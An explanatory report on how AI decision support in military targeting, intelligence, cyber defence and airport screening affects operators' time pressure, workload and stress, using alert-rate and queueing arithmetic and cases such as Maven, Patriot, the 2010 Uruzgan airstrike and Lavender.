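# Time pressure and stress from AI decision support in security and defence work

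## The operators, the tools, and what stress and workload mean

AI decision support is software that gives a person analyses, alerts, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, cyber defence teams and airports use it because their satellites, network sensors and X-ray machines produce more data than their staff can examine. The operator is whoever reads the output and acts on it, whatever their rank.

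One prominent military example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US Department of Defense. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials as saying that US forces used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2026 that 20 people in a US Army corps had used Maven to do the targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. The headcount does not show how hard those 20 people worked or how often they made mistakes. Human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, tries to measure both.

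### Four operators

A targeting officer looks for things to strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the officer does this on screen. Computer vision software finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video and puts a yellow box around it. The officer selects the box, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a similar process for satellite images, in which the detections reach the whole staff in real time and help them confirm or rule out enemy activity. The officer still has to decide whether the object in the box is a launcher or a lorry, and whether the law permits an attack on it.

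Software may classify a radar track as hostile, and an air defence officer then has to decide whether to fire before the object arrives. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft. *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, a review chapter by Yates, Klatzky and Young, cites the psychologist Christopher Wickens's suggestion that stress may have contributed, but treats it as conjecture.

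An intelligence analyst might have to judge whether troops near a border are exercising or preparing to invade. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists proposals from vendors and governments for software that maps forces, picks out odd ship movements, summarises news and warns of preparations for war. REASON, a US intelligence research programme, aims to develop software that challenges an analyst's draft conclusions. The analyst still weighs the sources and decides how much confidence to express in the report. Probasco and colleagues argue that more data will not remove that task, because some uncertainty about what an enemy will do cannot be eliminated.

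A cyber security analyst works through a queue of alerts. One alert might show an employee's account logging in from a new country and then downloading thousands of files. The software groups the related events, gives them a risk score and suggests cutting the laptop off from the network. The analyst has to decide whether the user is a thief or a colleague on a business trip, and a wrong decision could let a thief keep taking files or stop a colleague from working.

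At an airport, software draws a box around a shape that looks like a knife in an X-ray image of a bag. The baggage screener must clear the bag or send it for a hand search while passengers wait.

The screener has seconds to check a bag and the air defence officer perhaps minutes to decide, while the intelligence analyst may have days before a briefing. Any of them can still run short of time, so a common measure is useful.

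### Time pressure as a ratio

Time pressure is the state in which the time a task needs approaches or exceeds the time available. A ratio expresses it:

time ratio = time required ÷ time available

When the ratio of time needed to time available is 0.5, the operator has twice the time the task needs, and at 1 there is no slack. Suppose a cyber security analyst receives 8 alerts an hour and needs 6 minutes to check each one. The work takes 48 minutes of every 60, a ratio of 0.8. New software then cuts each check to 4 minutes by collecting the relevant records for her, but it also increases the number of alerts to 18 an hour. The work now takes 72 minutes for every 60 available, so the ratio has risen to 1.2 even though each check is a third shorter. She has to leave three alerts an hour unopened or rush through all of them.

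Researchers have used this ratio for decades. Derrick and Wickens mention earlier work that defined workload as time required over time available. *Operator work load* tested three measures on a large interactive computer system, and only the ratio and the operators' own rating of time stress proved significant and easy to use. *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load* used an air traffic control simulation to test a model in which the ratio determines both how heavy people rate their load and how well they perform. An experimenter can also set the ratio for each person. In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) trained 20 people to read the state of a system from a display, then allowed them 100%, 50% or 25% of their own mean time. If that mean counts as the time required, the ratios were 1, 2 and 4.

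The ratio is hard to interpret because the time required depends on how thoroughly the operator does the job. If the analyst closes each alert on the software's risk score alone, in 20 seconds, her 18 alerts take 6 minutes and the ratio drops to 0.1. She is no longer under time pressure, but she has also stopped verifying, which means checking the system's output against other evidence before acting on it. A low ratio is therefore a good sign only if the operator still does the checking that the job requires.

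### Why workload and stress need separate names

Workload is the share of a person's limited attention and memory that a task takes up. Stress is the bodily and mental response when a person judges that demands exceed their means of coping. Psychologists call that judgment appraisal. According to Yates and colleagues, a stressed person doubts that they can meet the demand and sees failure as a real threat to their welfare. The same queue of alerts can therefore stress a tired novice but not a rested expert. Someone who does not notice a danger feels no stress. Yates and colleagues give the example of a surgical attendant who does not know that the heart monitor has stopped working. A screener who does not know that the software has missed a knife is in a similar position, so an operator's calm is poor evidence that the system is working.

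Time pressure, workload and stress often rise together, but not always. Yates and colleagues discuss a 1986 experiment by Rothstein in which students predicted a value from the heights of two bars, half of them under a six-second deadline. The students missed some of the deadlines, so the time pressure was real. They had little at stake except their pride, and Yates and colleagues judge that the stress was probably minimal. The deadline still made the students weight the two bars more unequally than before.

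McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, looked for the effect of stress without limited time, because a deadline may change a decision simply by cutting it short. They studied 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. One group took the Trier Social Stress Test, in which a person speaks and does mental arithmetic in front of unresponsive judges. That group's anxiety scores on a standard questionnaire rose by almost 10 points, and their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, also rose. The comparison group, which did a harmless version of the test, showed no such rise.

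People can also stay calm during a demanding task. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, gave 42 pilots a memory test in which a digit appears and the pilot reports whether it matches one shown earlier. As the test became harder, accuracy fell from 96% to 88% and mean response time rose from 442 to 646 milliseconds. The half of the pilots who had not gone through a stress procedure beforehand had a heart rate of about 75 beats a minute during the test, against 76 at rest, and their anxiety scores hardly changed. The pilots did not rate their workload, so the evidence that it rose is their slower and less accurate answers.

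Workload can be high even when a task is not busy. Hart (2006) notes in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* that people can find it extremely taxing to watch a display on which almost nothing happens. AI decision support often leaves the operator with that job.

### What acute stress does to attention and memory

Acute stress is the response to a single, recent event, as opposed to strain that builds up over months. The nervous system quickly speeds up the heart, and a slower hormonal response ends in the release of cortisol. Yates and colleagues report broad agreement that acute stress narrows attention and worsens short-term memory. They also cite evidence that people under stress rely more on what they already know than on what is in front of them, which may help an operator in a familiar emergency but hinder them in a new one. An air defence officer whose attention has narrowed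 might notice the word "hostile" on the screen and overlook the airline timetable.

*The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) has the best numbers, pooled from 51 studies with 2,486 participants. It reports each effect as g, the difference between stressed and unstressed groups in standard deviations. Stress impaired working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and update it, by a modest 0.20. The impairment was 0.30 when the task put a high load on memory and close to zero at lower loads. Stressed people were also worse at ignoring distracting information (0.21) but better at holding back a habitual response (0.30). An operator verifying a recommendation often has to keep several pieces of evidence in mind while ignoring others, so these results suggest that stress would hurt verification in particular, although none of the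 pooled figures measures that directly.

The effect on working memory looks the most secure of these findings. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that the analysis had put several tests of attention and self-control in the wrong category, which would undermine the contrast between the two. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had little support in the literature. The analysis also found that stress makes it harder to switch between rules, but this was based on only six studies, and *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* has since reported a brief improvement instead.

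Even there, the pilots are an exception. Liang and colleagues expected stress to impair their memory but found no impairment at any level of difficulty. At the middle level, the stressed pilots did slightly better, with 95% correct against 92%, though a second measure of accuracy fell short of significance. One possible explanation is that performance follows an inverted U as the brain chemical noradrenaline increases. *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task* associates too little noradrenaline with fatigue, a medium amount with alertness and too much with stress. The test may also have been too easy. At its hardest, the pilots compared each digit with the one two places back, but Shields and colleagues counted such a test as high load only from three places back. By that standard, the pilots never reached the load at which stress clearly impairs memory.

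It is uncertain how far these findings apply to combat. Ethics rules prevent researchers from frightening people badly, and Yates and colleagues thought it impossible to say whether laboratory results hold for extreme stress. Shields and colleagues found that harsher procedures impaired working memory more, and their harshest category included an hour as a mock prisoner of war. The laboratory figures may well therefore understate the effect on an officer who believes that a missile is coming.

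### How researchers measure workload and stress

The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. During or just after a task, the operator gives ratings on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the pace felt), effort, performance and frustration. The overall score is a weighted average of these ratings. To set the weights, the operator goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to their own idea of workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it.

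Suppose that an analyst gives these ratings out of 100, where a high performance rating means that she thinks she did badly:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1,050, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 70. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here would be 52. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two methods. Some favoured the weighted score, some favoured the plain average, and some found no difference. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that the weighted version gives more insight for a reasonable burden on participants. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

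The questionnaire has other limits. A rating depends on what the person did just before, so a moderate task feels light after a very hard one. Ratings may also diverge from performance, since an operator can do well through effort that nobody could keep up for a whole shift. In 2006 Hart thought researchers were still far from agreeing on a threshold for excessive workload, though she suggested that a pooled analysis of the hundreds of existing studies might help to find one. A score of 70 therefore means little without a comparison, such as the same operator doing the same work without the software.

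Secondary tasks measure workload without relying on operators to rate it themselves. The operator does the main job and also presses a button whenever a tone sounds. Slow or missed presses suggest that the main job leaves little spare capacity. But the tone adds work, and some people will neglect the main job to answer it, so commanders are unlikely to allow it during a live air defence watch. A tone may also fail to detect the workload of a purely visual task.

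Heart rate can be measured continuously, but it rises with movement and coffee as well as fear, so it measures the body's arousal without identifying the cause. In the study of pilots, the difficult memory test had no detectable effect on heart rate in the calm group. In the stressed group, heart rate rose from 79 to 98 beats a minute during the stress procedure and was still at 85 during the memory test. By then the pilots' anxiety scores had returned to about their resting level, so a researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the stress was over.

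Cortisol, which researchers usually measure in saliva, reflects stress more directly, but it rises slowly. McGuire and Bernkopf looked for the rise in the last two of five samples, so the method cannot link stress to a single alert or decision. Cortisol also varies with the time of day and with food, exercise and smoking, so they tested people only from noon onwards and asked them not to eat, exercise or smoke for an hour beforehand. Cortisol also doesn't show how well a person is thinking. In the pooled studies, the size of the rise did not predict how much working memory suffered.

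### Errors of reliance

Researchers use separate terms to describe whether the operator was right to trust the software, which none of these measures records. Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking it oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a targeting officer approves a strike on a lorry that the software mislabelled as a launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when a screener passes a bag because the software drew no frame on the image.

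Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which the operator rejects automated advice that is correct or better than their own judgment. McGuire and Bernkopf attribute this reluctance to mistrust, either of automation in general or of a particular system that is prone to false alarms (alerts raised when nothing of concern is present).

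## How AI output can add work instead of removing it

An alert or a recommendation gives the operator something new to deal with. In the earlier example of an employee's foreign login and large download, the analyst has to notice the alert and stop what she was doing. She reads the summary and the risk score, then checks them, perhaps against the employee's travel bookings. If the bookings contradict the software, she has to find out which is right, which may mean phoning the employee. Then she records her decision and reasons.

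### The time budget of an AI output

In return, the software spares her some work, such as collecting the login and download records by hand. She saves time overall only if:

work removed > reading + checking + resolving

Noticing usually takes seconds, and she would have had to record her decision anyway, so the formula leaves both out.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software saves an analyst 5 minutes of collecting records per alert, but she spends 1 minute reading its output and 2 minutes checking it. When she disagrees with the software, resolving the disagreement takes another 10 minutes. If she disagrees on one alert in ten, that adds an average of 1 minute per alert, so the software adds 4 minutes of work and she saves 1 minute overall. If she disagrees on three in ten, it adds 6 minutes and each alert takes her 1 minute longer on average than it would without the software. She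 breaks even at two in ten.

If she stopped checking, she would save 4 minutes per alert, and a trial that timed her but did not score her decisions would make the software look successful.

Checking can take far longer than 2 minutes. For *SherAgent* (2026), researchers manually analysed 596 randomly chosen security alerts to see what an investigation involves. Most of the attacks combined two to four kinds of tactic, and some as many as seven, so an analyst has to trace a chain of events that may stretch over a long period. Some alerts kept coming back for more than a week. The researchers suspect that in those cases somebody had misidentified how the attacker got in or had failed to shut the attacker out, which would mean that the earlier investigation had only postponed the work.

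A shorter output gives the operator less to read but may leave out the evidence needed to check it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe preliminary results from military personnel who had to match missiles to missions. The personnel felt that a display with all the details gave them too much work. When they used a graphical display on which a search algorithm had already narrowed the options, they felt they lacked the detail to understand the problem fully.

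Watching for new information can also distract operators from another job they are doing at the same time. Shanker and Richtel (2011), in the New York Times article *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*, report on US Army tests in which soldiers operated a tank while monitoring remote video feeds. The soldiers often failed to see targets right around them.

Automating the manual part of a job does not remove the limit on how much one person can supervise. Cummings and Guerlain simulated the control of Tomahawk cruise missiles that needed only high-level instructions. Cummings and colleagues report that operators performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived every four minutes or every two.

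### The alert arithmetic

An operator's total load depends on how many alerts the software produces, and most of them may be false even if the software is accurate. The share of alerts that are true is:

share true = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The base rate b is the share of all events that are real attacks. The detection rate d is the share of real attacks that set off an alert, and the false alarm rate f is the share of harmless events that set one off.

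In an illustrative case, a network produces 10,000 events a day, of which 1% are real attacks. The software detects 95% of the attacks and has a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Real attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| All events | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The software classifies 95% of all events correctly, but only 95 of its 590 alerts (16%) are real. Harmless events outnumber attacks by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate on harmless events produces about five times as many alerts as the attacks do. If 0.1% of events were attacks instead of 1%, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit Axelsson with formally analysing this problem and consider it a main cause of analyst overload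 two decades later.

At three minutes each, the 590 alerts take 29.5 hours. One analyst on each of three eight-hour shifts provides 24 hours, so the time ratio is 1.23. The analysts can open 480 alerts and must leave 110 unopened. If they open them in random order, they will reach about 77 of the 95 detected attacks.

Without the software, though, the same three people could inspect only 480 of the 10,000 events in a working day, again at three minutes each, and would find about 5 attacks. Inspecting every event would take 500 hours of work. The software therefore lets them find about 16 times as many attacks in the same day. Similarly, NSCAI, a US commission on AI and national security, warned in *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* that the volume of data threatens to overwhelm intelligence analysts, and recommended that AI systems process all of it before a human reviews it.

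Both calculations are correct, so a useful tool can still leave its users more rushed. Before the software arrived, nobody could have expected three analysts to inspect 10,000 events, so they checked a sample. Now they have a list of 590 alerts, and any one they leave unopened may later turn out to be the attack. The software has cut the work of searching the whole network from 500 hours to 29.5, but it may also have led managers to expect a complete search.

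If the software caught every attack, the analysts would have five more alerts to open. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would cut the list to 194 alerts, about half of them real, and the work to 9.7 hours.

A developer can usually reduce a given detector's false alarms only by making it less sensitive, which means more misses. This can still be worthwhile. Suppose a stricter setting detects only 80% of attacks but has a false alarm rate of 2%. It produces 278 alerts, which take 13.9 hours, so the analysts can open all of them and find 80 attacks. With the more sensitive setting, they worked for 24 hours and found 77.

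### Alert counts from real security operations centres

A security operations centre is the team that monitors an organisation's networks for attacks. Published counts of the alerts these teams receive differ by orders of magnitude. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language model use in these centres, notes that no standard benchmark exists. It cites reports ranging from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, but also a source that puts the median organisation at about 100 and the largest at nearly 1,000. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) repeats an estimate of over 17,000 a week for a typical large organisation, or about 2,400 a day. The sources probably count different things. A centre may dismiss most of its alerts automatically, and a source could count them before or after that step.

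*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at one large centre. About 0.01% were linked to true attacks, 27% to failed attempts and 49% to legitimate activity. On the quietest day, two or three of the 24,000 alerts would come from true attacks. Examining all 24,000 at three minutes each would take 150 eight-hour shifts, so analysts cannot have examined more than a small part of them.

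The same breakdown helps to explain why estimates of the false alarm rate disagree. *Cutting the Fuse* puts the rate at over 51% and mentions studies that put it at 60% to 80%. (These percentages are shares of alerts, whereas f in the formula is a share of harmless events.) At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the rate would be 49% if only alerts about legitimate activity counted as false, and 99.99% if everything except true attacks did. An alert about a failed break-in is correct, but it takes the analyst's time and often requires no action.

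Most of these alerts come from ordinary detection rules, and vendors offer AI to reduce their number. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI that filters, ranks or groups alerts or helps analysts to interpret them. Few of the studies provide evidence from working centres, and most of the others used public test data or simulations. The evidence that analysts have too many alerts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI gives them fewer to deal with. *From Hype to ROI* does not resolve whether AI does so, because its model leaves out the time people spend on false alarms. The model includes only the true alerts that reach an analyst and assumes that earlier automation has dealt with the rest.

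### How false alarms and misses affect the operator

A false alarm takes up the operator's time at once, and she usually finds out within minutes that it was false. She spends no time on a miss, which she may learn of months later or never. In the illustrative example, the analysts could see up to 495 false alarms a day but none of the five missed attacks, so their opinion of the software will depend mostly on its false alarms.

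Human factors researchers distinguish between compliance, responding when the system gives an alert, and reliance, getting on with other work while it is silent. Frequent false alarms should weaken compliance, so that the operator responds late or dismisses a real alert. Frequent misses should weaken reliance. An operator who knows that the software overlooks attacks will start to watch the raw data herself, which brings back the work the software had removed. If she never hears about the misses, she will go on relying on the software.

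Alert fatigue is the decline in an analyst's response to alerts after long exposure to too many of them. Ndichu and colleagues define it as setting in when at least one of three quantities exceeds what the centre can tolerate: the share of alerts left undecided, the false positive rate, or the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. The evidence for the drop in accuracy is weak because it comes mainly from interviews with analysts about their own experience and from practitioners' reports.

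Analysts under this load skim for the alerts marked as most severe, depend too much on the tool's severity score, and write rules that suppress whole classes of alerts. Each habit saves time but increases the risk of missing a real threat. For example, a rule that suppresses all login alerts from one branch office will also suppress an alert about a thief who uses that office's network. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet*, such exclusions accumulate in detection rule sets and tend to stay there. After an operator stops seeing false alarms, the system may therefore miss more threats than it did when she complained about it.

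Cummings and colleagues describe how, in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, a relief valve stuck open with no indication in the control room, while hundreds of other alarms and warnings went off within a short time. The operators could not process them all. They concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that did not fit. Many of the alarms may have been correct, but they did not help the operators find the stuck valve.

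The Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when operators have too little time to check for false alarms. Its radar could display false targets when other Patriot batteries were nearby. In automatic mode, the operator had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire. Cummings and colleagues judge this too short to recognise a false target or check through other channels whether a real one was friendly. If a proper check took one minute, the operator would need four times the time available, a time ratio of 4. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in March and April 2003. Cummings and colleagues attribute such incidents at least partly to a poor understanding of what human supervisors can do. The automatic mode goes further than decision support, because the system fires unless the operator objects. But an operator who had to approve each launch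 within 15 seconds would have just as little time to check.

### The Uruzgan airstrike of 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. Analysts at a base in Florida watched video from a Predator drone and sent the drone's crew short messages about what they saw. No AI was involved, but detection software now does part of the analysts' job.

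The drone crew were at an Air Force base near Las Vegas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), they tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours. The American commander on the ground was seven miles from the vehicles and could not see them, so he depended on the crew's reports. He came to believe that insurgents were rushing to attack his troops, but the vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were there.

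Shanker and Richtel write that the drone crew watched the video while taking part in dozens of text and radio exchanges with analysts and troops. At moments there was also time pressure. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that at 5.31 that morning, the commander of an AC-130 gunship warned that he had enough fuel to stay for five minutes at most. Within about six minutes, the video analysts reported in chat messages that a child was near the vehicles.

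The explanation that the crew suffered from information overload appeared eleven months later, in an article by Shanker and Richtel. They attribute it to Air Force and Army officials, but the only one they quote on the point is an anonymous senior officer who had been briefed on the inquiry. He called information overload "an accurate description" and said nobody would have died if those involved had slowed down and thought deliberately.

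The official explanation was different. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) summarises the conclusions of Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation. He found that the drone crew reported inaccurately and "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan failed to analyse the situation properly, and the commander on the ground did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were heading. The summary gives training, communication and decision-making as the causes and does not mention overload. A US Air Force statement (2010) comes a little closer to describing overload, since it lists "information exchange" as a problem along with communication, experience and decision-making.

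McHale also blamed the crew's motives. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the geographer Derek Gregory's close reading of the investigation file, quotes McHale's conclusion that a "desire to go kinetic", meaning to use lethal force, had distorted the crew's reports. One of McHale's investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript that suggested a wish to confirm the vehicles as a target, and 13 more in which the crew altered the video analysts' assessments to match. The crew's commanding officer replied that such talk stayed inside the crew's intercom and did not affect what the pilot told the ground force. He also said the air controller on the ground had been eager for a strike before the crew were. Gregory thinks both sides were partly right, because others had already described the vehicles as a threat and the crew adopted that view enthusiastically.

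The transcript suggests that the crew read at least some of the analysts' messages about children and disputed them. This makes overload less likely to be the main cause, since an overloaded crew would be expected to miss such messages or lose track of them. Time was not short overall either. The ground commander waited for several hours before the attack, and McHale wrote that the crew and the command posts had wasted the time this gained. Overload may still have contributed, because a crew following many conversations has less attention for a message that contradicts what it believes, and the stress research discussed earlier suggests that people under strain fall back on what they expect. Outsiders cannot tell how large this effect was, because the military has not released the chat log that would show how many messages competed for the crew's attention in the minutes when the analysts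 reported the child.

Overload and a wish to strike need different remedies. Fewer messages or a more prominent alert might have saved lives if the crew lost the report of a child among other messages. But if they read the report and did not believe it, software that spotted the child sooner would have made little difference, and someone would still have had to settle the disagreement between the crew and the analysts before the helicopters fired.

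## How faster analysis shortens the time for each decision

The drone crew and commanders in Uruzgan spent more than three hours on a single convoy. Software that finds hundreds of targets creates a different kind of pressure, because the next target can arrive before anyone has finished with the last.

### Where the saved time goes

In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Suppose that one target takes an analyst 100 minutes, split in those proportions, and that new software cuts the collecting from 97 minutes to 7. She can spend the 90 minutes saved on the same target, which then gets 93 minutes of analysis instead of 3, or she can keep to 3 minutes of analysis and finish ten targets in the time that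 one used to take.

If she chooses more targets, her own work changes little, since she still has 3 minutes for each target. But the lawyer or commander who must approve her work now receives a target every 10 minutes instead of every 100. Unless approval also becomes faster or more approvers are added, that person becomes the bottleneck.

In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software that scans all the images will find objects that no analyst would have seen, and some of those objects will need a decision.

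Approval is harder to speed up than detection, partly because it involves waiting for other people. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes intelligence analysts who may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to validate the sources. The piece argues that speeding up one stage can increase friction between stages. It includes no measurements, but a simple queue model shows how this could happen.

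### A queue at the approver's desk

Suppose an officer reviews detections and takes 2 minutes over each on average, so that she can handle 30 an hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from an item's arrival to her decision:

mean time in system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of items she can review in an hour of steady work, here 30. If 24 items arrive each hour, the mean time is 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes. If arrivals rise by 19%, to 28.5 an hour, the mean time quadruples to 1/1.5 of an hour, or 40 minutes.

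| Arrivals per hour | Time ratio | Mean time in system | Average number of items on her desk | Share taking over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.80 | 10 minutes | 4 | 14% |
| 27 | 0.90 | 20 minutes | 9 | 37% |
| 28.5 | 0.95 | 40 minutes | 19 | 61% |
| 29.5 | 0.98 | 2 hours | 59 | 85% |

The model assumes that items arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average and that she takes items in order. The irregular arrivals and review times cause the waiting. If an item arrived exactly every 2 minutes and took exactly 2 minutes to review, no item would wait. The figures are long-run averages, and when items arrive almost as fast as she can review them, a queue that starts empty takes many hours to reach those averages.

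Individual items can be very late even though the time ratio stays below 1. In every row, she spends the same 2 minutes reviewing the item, and the rest of the time is waiting. So a longer queue shortens her decisions only through what she or her superiors do about it.

The backlog keeps growing while arrivals stay above 30 an hour. At 40 an hour it grows by 10 an hour, so 80 items are waiting after an eight-hour shift. With a second reviewer, each would receive 20 items an hour, the mean time would fall to 6 minutes, and every item would still get its 2 minutes of review. Without one, the officer has to leave items unread or work faster. She must average less than 90 seconds an item to keep up, and 78 seconds to bring the mean time back to 10 minutes.

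A reviewer with a backlog can start cutting her reviews short at once, without asking anyone, whereas training a second reviewer takes time and money. Her superiors would see that the backlog had gone, but they would not see why unless they timed her. Experiments with deadlines test whether people who hurry also follow the software more often.

### Why organisations choose more decisions

CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by two academics, describes how the US military has worked for decades to shorten the kill chain, the sequence of steps from identifying a target to striking it. In the Second World War, collecting aerial images and assembling a file on a target could take weeks or months. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers, which could be miles away by the time US radar had located them. Later, armed drones could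 both watch a target and fire at it.

If a launcher drives off 20 minutes after the software detects it, the officer with the queue will decide too late in 14% of cases when 24 items arrive an hour and in 61% when 28.5 do (last column of the table), even before allowing for the missile's flight time. This gives her a good military reason to spend less than 2 minutes on each item.

Output goals can also shorten the time for each decision. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that US Army leaders hoped Maven would help firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour* quotes the goal as helping "a commander" to process that number. Dismissing a target counts as a decision, so the goal does not imply 1,000 strikes. If one commander made every decision, each would get 3.6 seconds.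 If 20 people shared the work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds, or 36 if two people had to look at every target. The goal as quoted does not specify how many people would share the work.

According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, an early champion of Maven, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became rather than by technical milestones. This left them free to change direction when something did not work. But a team judged by efficiency can score better by reviewing less, unless its mistakes are counted too.

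Opponents are speeding up too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it. They warn that the need for speed could lead officers to delegate decisions to software even when they know that it introduces errors. The US Department of Defense's AI strategy, quoted in the CNA commentary, states that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". This policy encourages staff to use the time they save to make more decisions.

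### What the 18th Airborne Corps figures compare

The best-known evidence of how much work Maven saves comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. During a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the targeting cell of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had roughly 20 people. Probasco writes that it matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

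The comparison is between a war and an exercise, Scarlet Dragon, which starts with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. MeriTalk (2024) quotes General John Cogbill of the corps as saying that Scarlet Dragon began as an exercise in using AI to find potential targets and pass them digitally to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain". A soldier who approves a practice target does not risk killing civilians, and so has less reason to hesitate.

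Probasco does not give a number of targets per hour for "performance", and her paper omits details of the system because the military was still using it. The headcounts of 20 and 2,000 may also cover different jobs. The 20 people were the members of the cell itself, whereas Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff. At least 21 software companies also worked on the exercise version of Maven, and their employees are presumably not among the 20.

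Later accounts have changed the claim. The CNA commentary describes the corps as "reducing a team of 2,000 to just 20", although the 2,000 worked in a different organisation two decades earlier. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but her comparison shows a hundredfold difference in the number of staff.

If 3% of the work of 2,000 people was analysis, as Cukor's proportions suggest, it took the equivalent of 60 people working full time. A cell of 20 would have a third as much time for analysis, even if software had taken over all the collecting. This rough calculation is not an estimate of what happened in the exercises, because both inputs are imprecise and software may also have made the analysis faster. But it shows that a large reduction in staff can leave less time for judgment on each decision, even when most of the work that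 disappears is clerical.

CSIS is more optimistic. It points out that people can validate the labels that Maven's software puts on images, and concludes that the system can speed up targeting decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. That may be so, but we can't infer from this how long people spend validating the labels.

### The dispute over Lavender

The only widely reported figure for review time comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It examined Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each target, a rate of about 180 an hour, before authorising a strike. They said they used this time mainly to check that the target was a man.

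The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also say, in a footnote citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, that early reports were probably wrong to claim operators had only seconds for review. They interpret the military's use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. They do not offer another figure for review time.

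The two explanations are partly compatible. A commander who accepts low confidence has less reason to demand a long check, so permissive rules could shorten reviews even when time is not short. In the queue model, such rules would let a reviewer handle more items per hour. Slower software or more staff would then do little to lengthen reviews, because officers would already be doing all the checking their orders required.

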